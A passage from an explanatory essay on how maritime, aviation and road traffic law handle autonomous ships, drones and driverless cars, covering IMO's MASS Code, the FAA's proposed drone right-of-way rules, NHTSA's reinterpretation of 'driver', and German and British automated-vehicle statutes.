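In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the legal scholar Shani Friedman (2026) objects that the Code contradicts itself. It defines autonomous systems as ones that act without human intervention, but also requires human oversight, a responsible master and minimum staffing. She therefore doubts whether a completely autonomous function could exist in practice. She also found it unclear whether a remote operations center must have human operators or could run automatically.

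She worked from an advanced draft, and the adopted text resolves part of this. It defines a remote operator as a qualified person and allows each staffing document to assign a role either to crew on board or to operators ashore, so minimum staffing doesn't have to mean people on the ship. The contradiction is also smaller if "autonomous" describes a function under stated conditions. A system can choose its own course for hours while a person remains responsible for the ship, just as a captain remains responsible while asleep.

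The Code says operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions, and should have ample time to understand the situation first. In the crossing above, a system that hands over control 12 minutes before the collision leaves the operator enough time for a comfortable turn. With two minutes left, the operator may not have worked out which ship is which. The Code sets no minimum, so the value of human oversight depends on the warning time that each company proposes and each flag government accepts.

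Friedman's other objection concerns the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which gives foreign ships a right of innocent passage through a country's coastal waters. A crewless ship's passage might no longer be innocent if its sensors collected sensitive information or its systems disturbed local communications. But the relevant clauses cover acts "aimed at" collecting such information or interfering with communications, so unintended effects are a weaker ground for refusing passage than she suggests. A coastal government may not believe, however, that the effects are unintended.

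She also points out that UNCLOS defines pollution as something people introduce into the sea, which might exclude a spill caused by software. But the definition covers introducing it "directly or indirectly", and "indirectly" fairly clearly covers a company that sends an oil-burning ship to sea. UNCLOS also requires every ship to be in the charge of a qualified master and officers, which is probably the best legal reason for keeping a human master even where the technology doesn't require one. A court may have to decide whether a master in an office is "in charge" as the drafters of UNCLOS meant it.

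Coastal governments have kept some discretion over autonomous ships. The resolution urges them to facilitate autonomous shipping only if they are satisfied that the ship complies with the Code and with any additional measures needed in their waters. One government reminded the May session of its right to regulate the entry of such ships. But UNCLOS generally prevents coastal countries from imposing their own design and staffing rules on foreign ships in innocent passage, except where those rules give effect to generally accepted international standards. A voluntary code in its first year probably does not qualify as such a standard, so a government that wants to insist on the Code's requirements has a stronger legal basis in its ports than in its coastal waters.

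### National approval until 2032

Until IMO has a binding code, national authorities decide which ships may sail. Japan developed its own inspections before IMO's MASS Code existed. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency set out a certification process for vessels using innovative technology, including autonomous ships, in its guidance note MGN 664. Its code for small workboats has a separate annex for remotely operated vessels with nobody on board. National rules for small craft matter because the MASS Code was written mainly for large ships, and IMO only invites governments to apply it as far as practicable to ships under 500 gross tons.

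National routes let authorities learn from ships that already exist. They also let standards diverge, and a skipper can't tell from a crewless ship's flag how carefully it was tested. Several delegations at the May session said that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee such ships. The Cook Islands asked how IMO would secure a fair transition to other work for seafarers, particularly those from developing countries. The Code doesn't address this, and its training rules cover only people who still have jobs.

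IMO plans to use the voluntary years as an experience-building phase, in which governments gather evidence about the Code before making it binding. According to IMO's announcement, the committee's December 2026 session was to re-establish the working group that would develop a framework for the phase. The road map adopted in May has three strands: collecting data, analyzing it and drafting the binding version. It provides for four summary reports and a comprehensive one. Training standards follow the same pattern, with broad provisions now, guidance during the phase and mandatory standards later. Delegations also postponed some difficult issues to this phase, including a Saudi proposal on how people and automation should interact.

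How much IMO can learn from the phase depends on who reports. Companies and flag governments will have the logs, but an officer on a coastal cargo ship who had to swerve also has useful evidence, as does a fishing skipper who gave up a good spot because a crewless ship made him nervous. A repository that accepts reports only from operators would miss most of the burden on crewed vessels. IMO acknowledges that few fully crewless or remotely operated ships are in service, and several years with a few dozen ships may produce too few close encounters to show which rules work.

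The schedule calls for work on the binding code to start in 2028, adoption by July 1, 2030, and entry into force on January 1, 2032. The road map also includes a review of whether the code is mature enough, with the option of changing the 2032 date. The code would take effect through a new chapter of SOLAS, which is quicker than a separate treaty that each government would have to ratify. Under IMO's usual procedure, a SOLAS amendment counts as accepted unless more than a third of governments object or the objectors' combined fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The road map contains no matching project to amend the COLREGs, so on present plans a crewless ship in 2032 would need approval under binding rules but would follow the same crossing rules as in 1972 when it met another ship.

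## Who gives way when drones share the sky with pilots?

Aviation had a rule for pilotless aircraft long before there were delivery drones. Article 8 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, bars aircraft from flying without a pilot over a country's territory unless that country gives special authorization. It also commits every government to controlling such flights so as to "obviate danger to civil aircraft". The convention's drafters anticipated pilotless aircraft, unlike the drafters of the COLREGs, who never pictured a crewless ship.

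Article 8 is an approval rule, so it doesn't determine which aircraft should turn when two meet. It also left unclear whether "without a pilot" covers aircraft steered from the ground. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that maintains the convention's technical annexes, interprets the phrase as "without a pilot on board", so remotely flown aircraft need the special permission too. Under the MASS Code, by contrast, a master working from shore is still the ship's master.

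In 2012 ICAO added remotely piloted aircraft to Annex 2, which contains the rules of the air. These aircraft need permission from each country they cross, and the aircraft, the operator and the remote pilot all need certification. The 2012 provisions still do not cover aircraft flown by software with no human pilot. The annexes are standards for international flights, and few drones cross a border, so national and EU lawmakers have written most of the rules that drones follow.

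In the United States, section 91.113 of the federal aviation regulations requires each person operating an aircraft, weather permitting, to keep watch "so as to see and avoid other aircraft". Priority depends mainly on maneuverability, so a balloon, which can hardly steer, has priority over every other category of aircraft, and a glider has priority over an airplane. When two airplanes' paths cross, the one on the right has priority. The pilot who must give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft unless "well clear".

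### Why a drone cannot simply "see"

A lawyer could argue that "see" includes seeing through a camera. The look-out rule for ships leaves room for that reading because it adds "all available means" to sight and hearing. Section 91.113 has no such phrase, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ruled out that reading for small drones. Its rules require that the remote pilot or an observer be able to watch the drone with no visual aid except glasses or contact lenses.

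The FAA's *Regulatory Evaluation* (2015) for its small-drone rules named two safety issues with such aircraft, loss of control and a "different frame of reference." A pilot in a cockpit looks out from the aircraft that might be hit, while someone on the ground watches both the drone and an approaching airplane from a distance and may not be able to tell which is farther away.

Pilots must also be able to see and avoid drones, and they are bad at spotting them. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study of aircraft flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. In every case the researchers modeled, the pilot's chance of detecting a small drone was far below 50%. For drones like those hobbyists fly, it was well under 10%. Even if "see" were interpreted broadly enough for drones to comply, pilots would still be unlikely to spot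 small ones.

Engineers have tried to replace the pilot's duty to see and avoid other aircraft with a capability called detect and avoid. A sensor finds another aircraft, the system estimates whether the two paths conflict, and the operator or the software moves the drone away. This requires a numerical definition of "well clear," which human pilots judge by feel on each occasion. An industry standard for small drones uses 2,000 feet horizontally or 250 feet vertically.

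How well a drone can detect another aircraft depends partly on whether that aircraft transmits its position. With Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B), an aircraft works out its position by satellite and transmits it, with its altitude and speed, at least once a second. Transmitting is called ADS-B Out and receiving is called ADS-B In. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that drone companies considered ADS-B In the most effective way to detect aircraft that transmit, but it can't detect any others, and hills can block the signal at low altitude.

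Sensors that don't rely on a signal sent by the other aircraft all have weaknesses. The people GAO interviewed said cameras have trouble telling aircraft from birds, microphones pick up wind and highway traffic, and ground radar has a short range and is hard to move. Extra equipment also makes a drone heavier, and so more dangerous if it hits something.

### Two regimes in which the drone always yields

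Part 107, the FAA's first general rulebook for commercial drones under 55 pounds, took effect in 2016. It is separate from the ordinary flight rules, most of which do not apply to aircraft flown under it. The remote pilot must pass a knowledge test and keep the drone in sight and normally within 400 feet of the ground. The drone must yield to all other aircraft.

Under Part 107, pilots of crewed aircraft needed no new equipment or training. The rule works well while drones are few and close to their pilots, but read literally, it requires two drones that meet to each yield to the other. It also limits each flight to the distance at which a person can see a small object. The FAA can waive that limit, and had approved more than 1,000 waivers by December 2025, according to GAO. Applicants must show how they will detect other aircraft, and most approved waivers rely on ADS-B In.

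FAA officials told GAO that approving waivers takes a lot of staff time because, without agreed standards for detect-and-avoid equipment, they must judge each application separately. Delivery companies face a harder process because Part 107 does not let the FAA waive the sight rule for carrying other people's goods for pay. They must instead become certified air carriers and obtain exemptions. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counts seven certified drone carriers.

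The European Union wrote a broader regime based on risk. Implementing Regulation 2019/947 covers how people may fly drones, and Delegated Regulation 2019/945 covers the products. Flights in the "open" category need no prior approval, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay in sight and fly no higher than 120 meters. In the "specific" category, which includes most flights out of the pilot's sight, the operator usually assesses the risks and asks the national aviation authority for permission. The "certified" category covers flights such as passenger transport and has requirements closer to those for crewed aviation.

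In the EU's "open" and "specific" categories, the remote pilot must avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft. For the specific category, the EU's aviation safety agency accepts a risk assessment method called SORA, which sets approximate targets for detecting other aircraft. Where the risk of meeting a crewed aircraft is low, the operator should plan to detect about half of nearby aircraft, and where it is moderate, about 90%. An authority can therefore demand more from a drone in busier airspace without changing who gives way.

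The EU's U-space rules, which have applied since January 2023, add a duty for pilots. A government can designate a zone where drone flights need digital authorization and drone operators receive information about nearby traffic. Crewed aircraft that enter the zone without an air traffic control service must continuously transmit their position, for example with ADS-B, a low-power radio device or a mobile network. This duty is separate from priority, so if a glider pilot breaks the rule by entering without a transmitter, the drone operator must still act to avoid a collision.

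### From the pilot to the company

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a third kind of answer, Part 108, which would make flights beyond visual line of sight routine, mostly at or below 400 feet, for drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds. AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, argues in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that the patchwork of waivers and exemptions has made useful projects possible but kept them small. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects the rule to help emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics if its safety design is right.

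American flight rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. Part 108 would give most of that role to an organization. According to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), each company would need an operations supervisor, who answers for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who oversee individual aircraft. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate. Lower-risk companies would get permits valid for 24 months, while larger or riskier ones would need a certificate with no end date and a formal safety management system.

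The drones would not need traditional airworthiness certificates. Manufacturers would test them against industry consensus standards that the FAA accepts, according to the FAA's fact sheet. A companion rule, Part 146, would address encounters between drones, which Part 107 handles badly, by covering the companies that supply traffic data and help keep drones apart.

Moving the duty to a company makes sense when one flight coordinator watches several drones and nobody steers any of them. It gives an injured pilot an identifiable business to pursue, and it suits faults that affect more than one drone. On October 1, 2025, two Amazon delivery drones reportedly struck the same crane boom in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. AOPA thought this pointed to a systemic fault, though it acknowledged that the cause was still unknown. If so, a rule aimed at the pilot of each flight would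 not have fixed it, because only the company could correct the whole fleet.

AOPA agreed that drone flights beyond the operator's sight need established rules instead of case-by-case permission. It mainly objected to a clause that changes what its members must do.

### Priority for aircraft that transmit

Part 108 would add a paragraph to section 91.113 giving a drone operating under Part 108 "the right-of-way over other aircraft in flight unless" an exception applies. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) summarizes four exceptions. The drone must yield to crewed aircraft broadcasting their position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device, and to any aircraft taking off or landing at an airport or heliport. It must also yield in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports, and over the most densely populated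 areas.

This makes priority conditional on equipment. It reverses Part 107's presumption that drones yield to other aircraft, and it conflicts with the older ranking, which favors less maneuverable aircraft. A balloon without a transmitter would go from having priority over everything to yielding to a machine that can stop, climb or turn far more easily. Hang gliders and paragliders would be in a similar position. According to GAO, their US association told the FAA in 2022 that its pilots cannot give way to drones, which are hard to see and can be much faster and more maneuverable.

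AOPA couldn't see why the number of people on the ground should affect priority in the air. The likely reason is that in Class B and C airspace and over the densest areas, the proposal would also require drones to detect aircraft that don't transmit. The exceptions that make drones yield therefore match fairly closely the places where they should be able to find the other aircraft. Elsewhere, a drone might not detect an aircraft without a transmitter, and the FAA would require that aircraft's pilot to give way.

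But the pilot probably can't see the drone either. Small drones generally aren't allowed to use ADS-B Out, partly because so many transmitters could overload the frequencies that crewed aircraft use. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported objections to a "one-way visibility gap", in which a pilot who has bought a transmitter shows up on the drone company's screen but receives no signal in return. Drones broadcast a separate signal called Remote ID, but FAA officials told GAO they had not designed it for pilots to use. Its range varies greatly between devices.

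In "shielded areas", such as the space within 50 feet of power lines, railroad tracks, bridges and pipelines, drones would have priority even over aircraft that broadcast their position. According to AOPA, the FAA states this outright only in its explanation of the proposal, not in the proposed rule itself. The National Agricultural Aviation Association, whose members spray fields that power lines cross, reported with some alarm that the FAA saw only a "remote possibility" of a crop duster working in such places.

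### A crop duster and a delivery drone

Suppose a crop duster is spraying a field in open country, far from any airport. It has no ADS-B transmitter and doesn't need one there. At the end of a pass, the pilot pulls up to 200 feet to turn and levels off at 140 miles per hour. A delivery drone about five feet wide is crossing the farm at the same height, flying 60 miles per hour at a right angle to the airplane's path. The two will collide if neither acts.

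The drone and the airplane close at about 223 feet per second. If the pilot spots the drone at 1,500 feet, when it looks about as large as a match head held at arm's length, the pilot has just under seven seconds before the collision. The FAA's guidance for pilots allows 12.5 seconds to notice another aircraft, recognize the danger, decide, react and wait for the airplane to respond. The drone is also hard to notice because an object on a collision course barely moves across the windshield.

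Under current rules, the drone must give way. Part 107 requires it, and the exemptions that delivery companies use typically do too. But a drone that relies only on ADS-B In can't detect an airplane that isn't broadcasting its position, so it won't give way. The pilot's safety then depends on luck and on how carefully the FAA reviewed the company's detection plan.

Under the proposed rule, the crop duster would have to give way. The pilot would still have seven seconds at best, but after a collision the drone company could argue that the pilot had broken the priority rule.

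If the pilot carries a working transmitter and the drone detects it three miles away, the company has about 71 seconds to respond. A drone descending at 10 feet per second needs 25 seconds to drop 250 feet, though at this height it would have to climb, turn or stop instead. The strongest argument for transmitters is that they give the more maneuverable party ten times as long to act.

Small changes in the pilot's circumstances would change the answer under the proposal, though not under the present rules:

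| Crop duster's situation | Who gives way today | Who would give way under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Over a field, no transmitter | Drone | Crop duster |
| Over a field, transmitter working | Drone | Drone |
| Over a field, transmitter off or broken | Drone | Crop duster |
| Landing at an airport, no transmitter | Drone | Drone |
| Within 50 feet of a power line, transmitter working | Drone | Crop duster |

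A pilot whose transmitter fails in flight would lose priority without knowing it, and a fishing skipper would run the same risk under a rule of this kind. The FAA evidently saw the problem, because when it reopened the question in 2026, it asked whether existing devices could warn the user of a failure and what drawbacks requiring a warning would have.

AOPA also pointed out that population categories don't follow boundaries a pilot can see from the air, so priority could change mid-flight. It is also unclear when a departure ends and the aircraft loses the protection of the airport exception. AOPA's complaint that nobody knows which airports count is weaker, because the federal aviation regulations already define an airport as an area used or intended for takeoffs and landings. That would seem to cover a farmer's private airstrip.

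### The cost of being seen

According to GAO, aircraft must already carry ADS-B Out in Class A, B and C airspace, within 30 nautical miles of the largest airports, and in most airspace above 10,000 feet. Aircraft built without an electrical system, including balloons and gliders, are exempt in some of these places. Crop dusters and some helicopters don't need it because they work entirely at low altitude outside this airspace. Police and military aircraft can switch theirs off for sensitive missions, and federal law stops the FAA from requiring it on some military aircraft, including fighters and bombers.

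The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet, but decided against it because of the cost and burden. GAO did not estimate the cost of such a mandate. AOPA counts at least 17,000 aircraft without electrical systems, which are the hardest to equip. uAvionix's *Portable Electronic Conspicuity (EC) is Drone Repellent*, a manufacturer's sales pitch, puts the price of portable battery-powered transmitters at typically under $1,000. Equipping 17,000 aircraft would therefore cost, very roughly, at most about $17 million. Buying a transmitter for each of the more than 200,000 registered general aviation aircraft that AOPA counts would cost about $200 million, but many of those already have ADS-B.

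These costs would be bearable if suitable devices were on sale, but none were when the FAA made its proposal, because it had not yet set the standard for the alternative transmitter. The FAA had earlier written a standard for a simplified beacon for gliders, balloons and similar aircraft, but GAO found that no manufacturer had produced one, partly because of development costs. Tests of portable devices in 2024 also showed that the signal weakens depending on where in the cockpit the pilot mounts the device, which way it faces and how the aircraft is built, and that these losses can compound.

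AOPA also noted that the portable devices, as proposed, would transmit directly to other aircraft and not through the FAA's ground stations. A drone company that relied on data from those stations could miss aircraft carrying the devices, and the proposal does not explicitly require drones to carry a receiver. A pilot could therefore buy the device, keep legal priority and still go undetected by the drone.

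AOPA says that glider, balloon and ultralight pilots have wanted cheap portable transmitters for years, and it asked for a subsidy like the FAA's earlier ADS-B rebate. But some pilots worry about being tracked, for instance over noise complaints. Federal law bars the FAA from opening a civil investigation based solely on ADS-B data, but the agency can use the data in an investigation prompted by a complaint.

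AOPA opposes pilots losing priority because their aircraft lack a transmitter. It wants every drone that flies beyond sight to be able to detect every aircraft, and it wants the drone industry to pay for this. Drone companies reply that the sensors are heavy, expensive and unproven. The business aviation group NBAA proposes instead that every aircraft share its position, so that drones could avoid them all and the old priority rules could stay. A mandate could not fully achieve this, because transmitters fail and some military aircraft would not be covered.

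The drone companies' best argument is that the present rule also assigns a duty to a party that often can't perform it, since a drone with only ADS-B In can't yield to a crop duster it doesn't detect. But pilots already have a strong reason to avoid a collision that could kill them, so a duty to yield would add little. A drone company risks a machine and a parcel, so the duty gives it a reason to buy better sensors, post observers or route its flights around fields during the spraying season. Nineteenth-century railroads bought safety equipment slowly while their workers bore the legal risk of accidents, and a drone company with presumptive priority could be similarly slow to invest in safety.

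The FAA had doubts about a rule similar to the one it proposed in 2025. In 2022, an advisory committee recommended that aircraft without transmitters yield to drones. The FAA told GAO that this overlooked low-flying aircraft without ADS-B and police or defense aircraft flying with it switched off, which might not be able to give way. The 2025 proposal added exceptions for some places but would still require such aircraft to yield over open country.

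### A rule still under review

The proposal drew about 3,100 comments by October 2025, and more than half discussed right-of-way. Many commenters supported wider use of transmitters, and some wanted them to be compulsory at low altitude. According to the FAA, a smaller group opposed new equipment requirements for crewed aircraft and thought drones should carry more of the cost. Others warned that rules varying from area to area would confuse pilots. The count isn't evidence of which side is right, since associations encourage their members to write in, but it does show that right-of-way bothered people more than any other part of the very long proposal.

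The FAA held two listening sessions with manufacturers and industry associations on January 6, 2026, and then reopened comments for 14 days from January 28. It asked only about transmitters and other ways to make crewed aircraft detectable, with seven questions covering which devices already exist, how quickly others could reach the market, what standard they should meet and whether they could protect a pilot's anonymity. The FAA did not directly ask whether priority should depend on equipment, and it did not issue the revised proposal AOPA had requested.

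The rule was meant to keep up with technology, but the process has been slow. The advisory committee began work in June 2021, and the FAA published its proposal nearly 11 months after Congress's deadline. A June 2025 executive order called for a final rule by February 1, 2026. The FAA sent its final text to the White House budget office's regulatory reviewers on July 10, and they still had it on December 3 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Congress's deadline for the final rule passed on December 7 without one, and the review was still open the next morning (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final text is not public, so the FAA may have kept the clause, narrowed it or dropped it. Meanwhile, companies that want to fly drones beyond sight must still apply for waivers and exemptions, and their drones must still give way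 to crop dusters.

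## Can a traffic law written for drivers govern a car without one?

Lawmakers have barely changed the rules of the road for driverless cars. A robotaxi must stop at a red light and wait for a pedestrian on a crossing, just as a human driver must, and it owes a cyclist the same duty whatever equipment the cyclist carries. But traffic codes place these duties on a driver.

The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic and the 1968 Vienna Convention, which replaces it between countries that have joined both, require every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. The Vienna Convention's definition of a driver includes someone leading cattle along a road, but the driver must be a person.

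Lawmakers' responses to driverless cars range from reinterpreting the word "driver" to writing a new statute. Because they were all dealing with much the same kind of car, road law is better than maritime or aviation law for comparing these options.

### When the software is the driver

In the United States, the states regulate how people drive, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for how companies build vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. NHTSA can test the vehicles afterwards, so it needs a test procedure for each requirement.

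In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how the standards applied to a car it was designing without a steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. The company feared that passengers with controls would override better decisions by the software. It suggested three ways to read the word "driver". NHTSA could treat the word as meaningless in a car without a driver and ignore any requirement that mentioned it. It could take the word to mean the software. Or, for rules about where to put equipment, it could treat the left front seat as the driver's position, whoever sat there.

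NHTSA (2016) replied 12 weeks later, starting from the premise that the software was the driver. Its regulations define a driver as the occupant seated immediately behind the steering control. Nobody in Google's car could meet that definition, so the agency found it more reasonable to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" was doing the driving. This stretched the text a long way, since software is not a seated occupant, and the agency promised to consider updating the definition.

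Under the new reading, the software could be the "operator" of a turn signal, for example. But the reading could not resolve requirements that mentioned the human body. The brake standard requires a foot control. The lighting standard requires a headlamp switch that the driver can work with a simple movement of the hand or foot, and a turn signal that someone can cancel manually. Google's software had no hands or feet with which to meet these requirements. NHTSA concluded that an interpretation may clarify a term but may not contradict clear language, even if the result would be good policy.

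Other requirements had no such language, but treating the software as the driver still did not show that the car met them. The driver must be able to operate certain controls and see the warning lights. NHTSA agreed that the driver here was the software, but it had no way to test whether software could do either, so it would not accept that the car complied without a formal change to the rules. Bennett Moses's imaginary braking rule, which depended on what "becomes visible to a driver", has the same weakness.

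The letter was therefore quick but narrow. NHTSA confined it to the facts Google had described and kept the right to change its mind.

### Ten years to remove a brake pedal

NHTSA suggested two other routes, a temporary exemption and a later amendment. A manufacturer can get an exemption by showing that its design is as safe as the standard requires. This works much like equivalence, except that an exemption covers a limited number of vehicles for a limited time. In 2020 the agency granted its first exemption for a self-driving vehicle to the startup Nuro, whose small delivery vehicle carries no people.

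In July 2026, NHTSA granted Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox a larger exemption, which lets it charge for rides in cars without steering wheels once state and local authorities agree (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of these cars over two years. Amazon hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 a year, so the allowance would cover three months' production. An exemption is suitable for a trial, but hardly a basis for mass production.

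NHTSA has been slow to amend its standards. In 2022 it finished adapting its crashworthiness standards, which protect people once a crash happens. The standards that help prevent crashes came later, as the law firm Sidley explains in *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA did not propose changing the foot brake requirement until June 2026, more than ten years after the letter to Google. According to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, a vehicle that no human will ever drive would need no hand or foot brake control. It would still have to stop within the same distance, but NHTSA would test stopping distance another way. Cars with manual controls would remain under the old rule.

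The amendment is carefully drafted, because it drops the old standard's requirement for a brake pedal but keeps its requirement for a short stop. NHTSA has to amend each standard separately, though. It has proposed changes to the rules on gear displays, windshield wipers and tire labels, and Overdrive's *DOT clearing way for driverless trucks with wiper, mirror, steering exemptions* (2026) lists more that the agency plans to revise, including the rule on sun visors. None of the 2026 proposals had become final by early December, when the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, hoped to have final rules soon.

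Some companies have not waited for new rules. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator and the successor to Google's project, put its software into ordinary cars that still have a steering wheel and pedals, so it needed no new reading of the brake standard. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or outside mirrors, and Tesla certified the car itself without seeking an exemption. NHTSA opened an inquiry in September 2026, the same week that Tesla began carrying passengers in the car in Austin, according to *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Tesla had until October 30 to answer, and has since started service in Dallas. The reasoning in the 2016 letter would not help Tesla meet the brake standard.

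Removing the pedal requirement does not show that the car drives well, and no federal standard measures that yet. NHTSA is developing the first one and, until it is ready, relies on its power to investigate defects and oversee recalls. So a decade of reinterpreting rules, granting exemptions and amending standards has mostly cleared obstacles for manufacturers, while the states have had to decide whether a particular system is fit to carry passengers.

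### A treaty that counts the driver as present

The parties to the Vienna Convention chose a deeming clause. In 2016 they had already adopted a modest one that covered driver assistance systems and still assumed a human driver. It treats these systems as compatible with the driver's duty of control if they meet international technical rules or if the driver can override them or switch them off.

Article 34 *bis*, in force since July 14, 2022, treats a moving vehicle as having a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with the country's technical rules for vehicles, any international ones that apply, and the country's laws on how such vehicles may operate. The text appears in the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021). A new definition excludes ordinary cruise control by requiring the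 system to carry out the whole task of moving the car on a sustained basis, including watching the road, responding to events and signaling.

Under the article, each country sets its own safety standard, and the article has effect only in the territory where that country's rules apply. A driverless shuttle with German approval could serve the town of Kehl, but if it crossed the Rhine to Strasbourg, complying with German rules would no longer satisfy the requirement for a driver. The shuttle would have to comply with French law. A person could drive the same route on a German license, because much of the Convention's purpose is to make licenses and vehicles acceptable across borders.

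There is a good case for this limit. The parties did not have to agree on what makes software safe, which might have taken many years, and no country had to admit cars it had not judged for itself. The amendment entered into force less than two years after the meeting that discussed it. The resulting patchwork of national rules greatly hinders long-distance trucks but has little effect on robotaxis, which mostly stay in one city.

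A less obvious gap is that Article 34 *bis* treats the requirement to have a driver as met but doesn't assign the driver's other duties to anyone. Under the Convention, a driver involved in an accident must stop, for example, and must notify the police if someone is hurt. IMO's reviewers found the same problem with rescue duties on a ship with nobody aboard.

The deeming clause also does not cover countries that belong only to the older Geneva Convention, such as the United States and Japan. That treaty also defines a driver as a person. Both countries still allow driverless services, which implies either that they read the treaty generously or that no treaty partner is willing to complain.

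### Germany keeps a human in the law

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act twice, taking opposite positions on who counts as the driver. The first amendment, in 2017, let drivers hand over control to an automated system and turn their attention away from the traffic. The person who switches the system on remains the driver while it steers, whereas NHTSA had treated Google's software as the driver.

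The human driver must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals, or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer handle the driving. This duty is awkward because someone who may lawfully look away from the road, for example to read e-mail, can miss those circumstances. After a crash, the dispute will be about what that person should have noticed. The amendment at least requires the car to record the time and place of each change of control, so a court can establish whether the human or the system was driving.

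The second amendment, in 2021, allowed cars with no driver in approved operating areas. A federal authority must approve the vehicle, and an authority under state law must approve the area. The law also created the role of technical supervisor, a person who need not be in the car but must be able to switch it off remotely and approve maneuvers it proposes.

Suppose a broken-down truck blocks the lane, and the only way past is across a solid white line. Most human drivers would look carefully and go around. The car may not break the rule on its own initiative. It must stop in a safe state, propose a way past to the supervisor and supply the information needed to judge it. The lawmakers kept the discretion that good driving sometimes requires, but gave it to a person. A robotaxi in this position therefore has to wait whenever the supervisor is busy, which might not matter with ten cars but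 could matter very much with thousands.

Germany's 2021 provisions on driverless cars change little for crash victims. German law has long made a vehicle's keeper, usually the owner, pay for injuries the vehicle causes in operation, whether or not anyone drove badly, so that rule could cover a driverless car almost unchanged. The 2021 provisions are close to a supplementary code inside the old statute. They add their own approvals and roles and leave the ordinary traffic rules in force.

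### Britain writes a new regime

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 followed a 2018–2022 review by the law reform commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland. The Act's central idea is that when a car drives itself, a company should be responsible for how it drives.

A vehicle must first pass a self-driving test, which requires that it be able to travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching the road ready to step in. This excludes every system that depends on an attentive driver, and the Act restricts marketing that could mislead people into thinking such systems are self-driving.

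If the transport secretary authorizes the vehicle, an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or the software developer, becomes responsible for how it drives. The company must be identifiable before the first trip, so it can be held to account after a crash without anyone first having to work out which supplier wrote the faulty component.

The Act then distinguishes two kinds of journey. In the first, a person called the user-in-charge sits where they could take control but leaves the driving to the car. The user-in-charge has immunity from offenses that arise from the way the car drives but remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance. In the second, the car carries only passengers or nobody, and a licensed company called a no-user-in-charge operator must oversee the trip.

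If the car reaches a situation it cannot handle, it issues a transition demand and gives the user a set period to take over. The user's immunity ends when that period runs out, and the user is then responsible for the driving like anyone else. The British scheme makes the period part of the authorization, so a regulator has to judge its length in advance and the user can know what to expect. IMO's code for autonomous ships, by contrast, sets no minimum warning for a remote operator.

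The Act also requires the government to write a statement of safety principles designed to ensure that authorized vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads become safer overall because of them. That standard is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is also harder to measure, because crash statistics don't separate careful and competent drivers from the rest.

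The Act provides for two kinds of investigation. The regulator can demand information, interview people and search premises to enforce the rules. Independent inspectors study incidents to prevent future ones rather than to establish blame, which should make engineers more willing to talk to them. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, with a more serious offense if someone dies or is seriously injured. California had reason to want such a rule in 2023, when its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked the permit of the robotaxi company Cruise after claims that the company had paused a crash video before the part in which the car dragged a pedestrian, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

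Under a 2018 act, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself must pay the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

One rough test is whether a regime would still work if the old rulebook disappeared. By that test, the British Act is a purpose-built regime for approval and responsibility, but it extends existing law on conduct. Under the Act, a car commits a traffic infraction if, while driving itself, it does something that would be an offense with a person in control. Without the existing traffic laws, the company would have a duty to drive legally but no rules defining legal driving.

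All this has taken time. The Act became law in May 2024, and the government planned commercial pilots from spring 2026 and full implementation in the second half of 2027. In July 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, still listed secondary legislation, guidance and approval processes among the work ahead. Google waited 12 weeks for its letter, while a company that wants a British authorization may wait three years from the day the Act passed, although it will get far more certainty.

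### New UN rules, and amendments to about 90 old ones

Some of the technical rules that Article 34 *bis* relies on come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations sets vehicle standards well beyond Europe. In June 2026 the Forum adopted two instruments on automated driving with much the same content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains why it needed both. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, and they recognize one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to put it into domestic law.

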